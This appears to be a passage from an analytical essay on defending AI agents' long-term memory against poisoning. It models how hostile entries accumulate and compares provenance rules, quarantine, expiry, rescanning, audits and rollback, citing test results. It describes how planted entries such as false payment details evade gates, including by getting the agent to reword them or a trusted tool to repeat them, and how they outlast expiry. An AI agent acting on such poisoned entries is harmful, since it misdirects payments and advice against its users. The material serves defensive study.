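A spam message usually does its harm soon after it arrives, or not at all. A hostile entry in memory can do harm for as long as it stays there. Suppose attackers offer a company's agents *a* hostile entries a day, the gate passes a share *m* of them, and the company removes a share *r* of the stored ones each day. The stock stops growing when removals equal arrivals:

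r × stock = a × m, so stock = a·m/r

With 20 hostile entries offered a day and a gate that passes 5%, one gets in each day.

| Share removed per day | Stock after 30 days | Stock after a year | Final stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 365 | No limit |
| 1% | 26 | 97 | 100 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The gate catches 95% of hostile entries throughout. If its false positive rate also stays level, it holds up by the standard used for spam filters. But the hostile entries it misses stay in memory, so their number grows every month unless they are removed.

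Halving *m* and doubling *r* have the same effect on the final stock. If the company starts out removing 1% a day, either change lowers the stock from 100 to 50. Doubling *r* lowers it sooner because it clears old entries faster. After thirty days, the stock would be about 77 if the company had doubled *r*, compared with 87 if it had halved *m* by improving the gate.

The size of the stock matters less for a targeted attack, since one entry can be enough. Suppose the agent has a 1 in 30 chance of using a given entry on any day, and the first use does all the damage, for example by sending a payment to the wrong account. If the company removes 1% of hostile entries a day, the agent will use about 78% of them before they are removed. Halving *m* halves the losses, but doubling *r* to 2% a day only lowers that share to 63%. Removal prevents most losses only if it is faster than use. For example,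 if the company removes 10% a day, the agent will use 26% of the entries.

The formula is also too optimistic in two ways. It leaves out the copies that agents make when they summarise or reuse entries. If they copied 0.5% of the hostile stock each day, the stock would level off at 200 instead of 100 at a removal rate of 1%, and if copying outpaced removal, it would grow without limit. The formula also assumes that all hostile entries are equally easy to find. If no check can detect one in five of them, then even with 10% of the others removed each day, the stock after a year is 81 instead of 10, including 73 undetectable entries.

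### Recording where an entry came from

A gate that can't recognise a false statement can still limit what the agent does with it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes tying an entry's authority to its origin. Statements from the user or a trusted tool can lead directly to actions such as payments. Before acting on text from an untrusted source, or on anything it has written based on that text, however harmless the new wording looks, the agent needs confirmation from two independent trusted sources or the user's approval of that exact action. The office assistant that received a false change of address could still store the new address, but would need that confirmation or approval before sending anything there.

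In Louck's tests on eight models, no attack led to a harmful action under this rule. Some of the attacks disguised the hostile text by getting the agent to reword it or a trusted tool to repeat it, and 47% of these succeeded against a defence that traced which texts an entry came from.

Louck also tested a model that judged entries by their content. At a setting that allowed every legitimate action, 26% of disguised attacks succeeded. A stricter setting cut that to 4% but allowed only a third of the legitimate actions.

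The perfect score depends on the system labelling every origin correctly, which Louck assumes. A hijacked trusted account would get the wrong label, just as a hijacked email account gets past checks on the sender's history. Requiring a second source limits the damage.

The rule also makes the assistant somewhat less useful. When Louck removed users' option to confirm an untrusted entry, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. With that option, users still have to approve actions that no trusted source supports. The rule covers actions but not advice, so the assistant could still recommend ABC Travel Support.

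A simpler approach is to cap each entry's trust score at that of its source. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) takes this approach and reports that a hostile entry can earn high trust by sounding confident. In the hospital test by Sunil and colleagues, the attacker was an ordinary user, and the model gave 54 hostile entries the maximum score. A cap would have helped there only if the system trusted one user's claims less when answering another.

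Caps and penalties can also exclude accurate information. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which heavier penalties for untrusted sources improved accuracy but could also exclude legitimate evidence. Such penalties could block a genuine change of address, which often arrives in an ordinary email from outside the company.

### Quarantine and expiry

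Forcepoint proposes that a system give each new entry a risk score. Phrases such as "from now on" and suppliers new to the agent raise the score, and entries about payments or security contacts get extra weight. An entry that contradicts an existing one waits until the user confirms it. For risky entries in general, ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* lists rejecting the entry, quarantining it, asking the user, or marking it as untrusted. Neither report gives an error rate for the proposal.

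Quarantine delays useful information and adds to the user's work. It seems most worthwhile for rare changes where a mistake would be expensive, such as new bank details. If the agent asked about every new fact, users would probably start approving them without reading them.

A mark on an entry also has no effect unless the memory system acts on it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, loaded five memory systems with a withdrawn policy and its replacement. Two returned the withdrawn policy even though they had marked it as no longer valid, one by default and the other after the researchers changed a setting. Both ranked it above the current policy, and agents that used them took the forbidden action in 43% of trials. Telling the agents to disregard outdated facts lowered that only to 37%. When the systems withheld marked entries from the agents, the agents never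 took the forbidden action in 1,620 trials.

That filter works only if entries are marked reliably. Shen and colleagues also built a guard that looks for contradictory entries and withholds the older one. When the memory systems had to work out from plain text which policy was outdated, the guard wrongly withheld 22 of 132 current facts.

Expiry limits hostile entries without anyone having to recognise them. If one hostile entry arrives each day and every entry from an untrusted source expires after 90 days, memory holds at most 90 hostile entries at a time, including at most 18 from the fifth that can't be recognised. But a supplier's genuine phone number expires on the same schedule as a planted one, unless the owner exempts entries that a user has confirmed.

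A ninety-day expiry also leaves enough time for an attack that needs only a few weeks. Lin and colleagues describe another way around expiry, in which the agent's later updates keep renewing the planted text. They add that systems that keep the most used or most recent entries may preserve hostile ones and discard legitimate ones. Gradually giving older entries less weight has done little so far. Zang and colleagues found that about half or more of their attacks still succeeded against it.

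Some memory entries should have their own expiry dates. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with payment instructions that are valid until 30 June. If the agent stores the instructions without the date, it may still follow them in July.

### Rescanning old entries and auditing a sample

Microsoft rechecks mail for 48 hours after delivery. The owner of a memory gate could recheck entries with each new version of the gate for as long as the entries exist. A newer version could then catch malicious entries that an earlier one let in.

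Rechecking also creates new chances to reject legitimate entries. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured this on five long conversations that contained no attacks. When the agent's own model screened each message before storage, it blocked 0.4% of them. In a separate test, the same model was given different instructions and rechecked entries each time the agent retrieved them. It withheld 2.2% of the entries it judged, and 14.9% of questions lost at least one entry. A hand check of a sample of 50 withheld entries found good grounds for withholding only two.

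The agent's answers didn't get measurably worse, although the test could have missed a drop of two or three percentage points. Running all of Bhowmik's defences together made the models process 4.5% more text.

The recheck withheld 2.1% of all stored entries at least once. If a rescan deleted the same share from a memory with 10,000 legitimate entries and 100 hostile ones, it would delete 210 legitimate entries, more than twice the number of hostile ones. Quarantining suspicious entries would therefore be safer than deleting them. Bhowmik thinks the recheck made so many mistakes because it was given only a short extract, and suggests adding the original message and the user's question. This is untested, and the owner would have to keep the original messages and pay for more processing.

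A random audit can check whether the gate is keeping hostile entries out. A person who reads 300 random entries from the same memory has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 100 hostile ones. If there is only one hostile entry, the chance is 3%, so random audits are a poor way to find a targeted attack. A second sample, taken from the entries the gate refused, would show how many legitimate ones it is wrongly refusing.

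An auditor who spends 30 seconds on each entry takes two and a half hours to read 300, and has to read other people's private notes. The auditor would also need to know where each entry came from, since a false address looks like a real one. YouTube and Meta already measure harmful content by sampling, but we can only guess how well auditors would do with agent memory.

### Undoing a bad entry

Chen and colleagues tested how well agents could repair a poisoned memory, using 310 cases and 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. The hostile content got into memory in 84% of cases. The agents then received a fixed, neutral clean-up request that didn't name the hostile entry. In 56% of the poisoned cases, they removed the hostile content without losing any of the legitimate memories that the test required.

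Restoring an old snapshot of the whole memory avoids having to find the hostile entry. *ChronoMem* (2026) does this, instead of only telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date. But if the owner discovers an attack after 60 days, restoring the memory also removes 60 days of legitimate entries. According to Lin and colleagues, a rollback also has to preserve any deletions and access changes made since the snapshot, and *ChronoMem* doesn't cover outside effects in general, so a payment already made would still need separate action.

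Removing only the hostile entry and everything the agent derived from it would lose less. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes a system for privacy requests that could probably do this for poisoned entries too. For each entry, the system records everything that was in the model's context when the model wrote it. When a user deletes a message, the system makes every entry recorded as depending on that message unreadable, including entries that took nothing from it.

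How much is lost depends on how much text the model reads before writing an entry. If the owner deletes a random share *p* of messages, an entry that depends on *f* messages survives with a probability of about:

(1 − p)^f

If the owner deletes 1% of messages, an entry based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, while one based on 130 has a 27% chance. In their tests, Ameur and colleagues lost 73% of derived entries when the model summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it took notes on four messages at a time. Lin and colleagues report that the F1 score of the agent's answers fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with session summaries, and from 31.8 to 30.7 with the shorter notes. The shorter notes were therefore easier to repair and gave better answers even before any deletion. The owner can have the model rewrite the lost entries from the remaining messages, which takes one model call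 for each affected session or group of messages.

### What attackers learn from refusals

A spammer can use a test account to see whether a message gets past the filter, but an outsider usually can't see whether someone else's assistant has stored a message. The assistant shouldn't reveal this, because a sender who gets the reply "I can't save this address" can reword the message and try again.

The gate can report a refusal to the user without revealing it to the sender. That doesn't work when everyone shares one memory, because the attacker may be one of the users. Refusing silently would reveal less to the attacker, but an honest user might then believe that the agent had saved a new address when it hadn't.

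Secrecy probably helps only a little, since Zang and colleagues' attacks often worked without any feedback from the target.

### What each position predicts

If attackers keep getting better at evading filters, a growing share of hostile entries will pass memory gates, even when owners update them. This could happen quickly because attackers can practise on free memory software. Limits on what an agent may do with untrusted entries would then matter more than the gate.

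If maintenance is enough, that share should stay level wherever owners get prompt reports and can pool them. Large assistant providers would then do better than companies that run their own agents. But Barth and colleagues' proof that reacting can be enough assumes the defender sees the attacks, and many memory attacks may go unnoticed.

If costs decide the outcome, the number of attempts should rise and fall with the profit. A memory entry that biases recommendations earns its promoter a little each time the agent uses it, so doubling the removal rate roughly halves the earnings. Promoters should give up when the earnings no longer cover their costs, while attacks on large payments should continue. Asking users for confirmation should also lead some attackers to trick the user instead, as criminals did when banks introduced one-time codes.

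A gate's owner could test these predictions by running last year's gate and this year's on the same new attacks, with both set to the same false positive rate. If the maintenance view is right, only the old gate will have got worse since its release. If the new gate also does worse than the old one did when it was new, that supports the erosion view. If real attempts become rare even though test attacks still get through, costs are the more likely explanation.

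### Is email the right precedent?

ITPro quotes a Forcepoint researcher who compares checking memories with inspecting files, emails and network traffic. The comparison may be misleading, because spam filtering is an easier task. A spam filter looks for unwanted mail, most of which arrives in bulk. A memory gate has to decide whether a statement such as "Our supplier has a new bank account" is true and whether its source had the right to make it, and the wording would be the same if the statement were false or unauthorized.

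The spam tests contain few forged payment requests written for one company, which are the emails most like a poisoned memory. A person also usually reads an email before acting on it, while an agent may act on a stored entry that no one has read. A 99.98% catch rate for spam is therefore no reason to expect a similar rate from a memory gate.

The objection has less force against the six conditions, because other kinds of filter depend on them too. Scams in which the victim authorises the payment are a closer match than spam, because they look like ordinary payments and victims may report them years late. British losses from these scams rose overall between 2020 and 2025, but fell for the kind that banks can often catch by checking names against account numbers. Other measures may have contributed to that fall, but the name check, like Louck's requirement for independent confirmation, relies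 on a record that the attacker didn't write.
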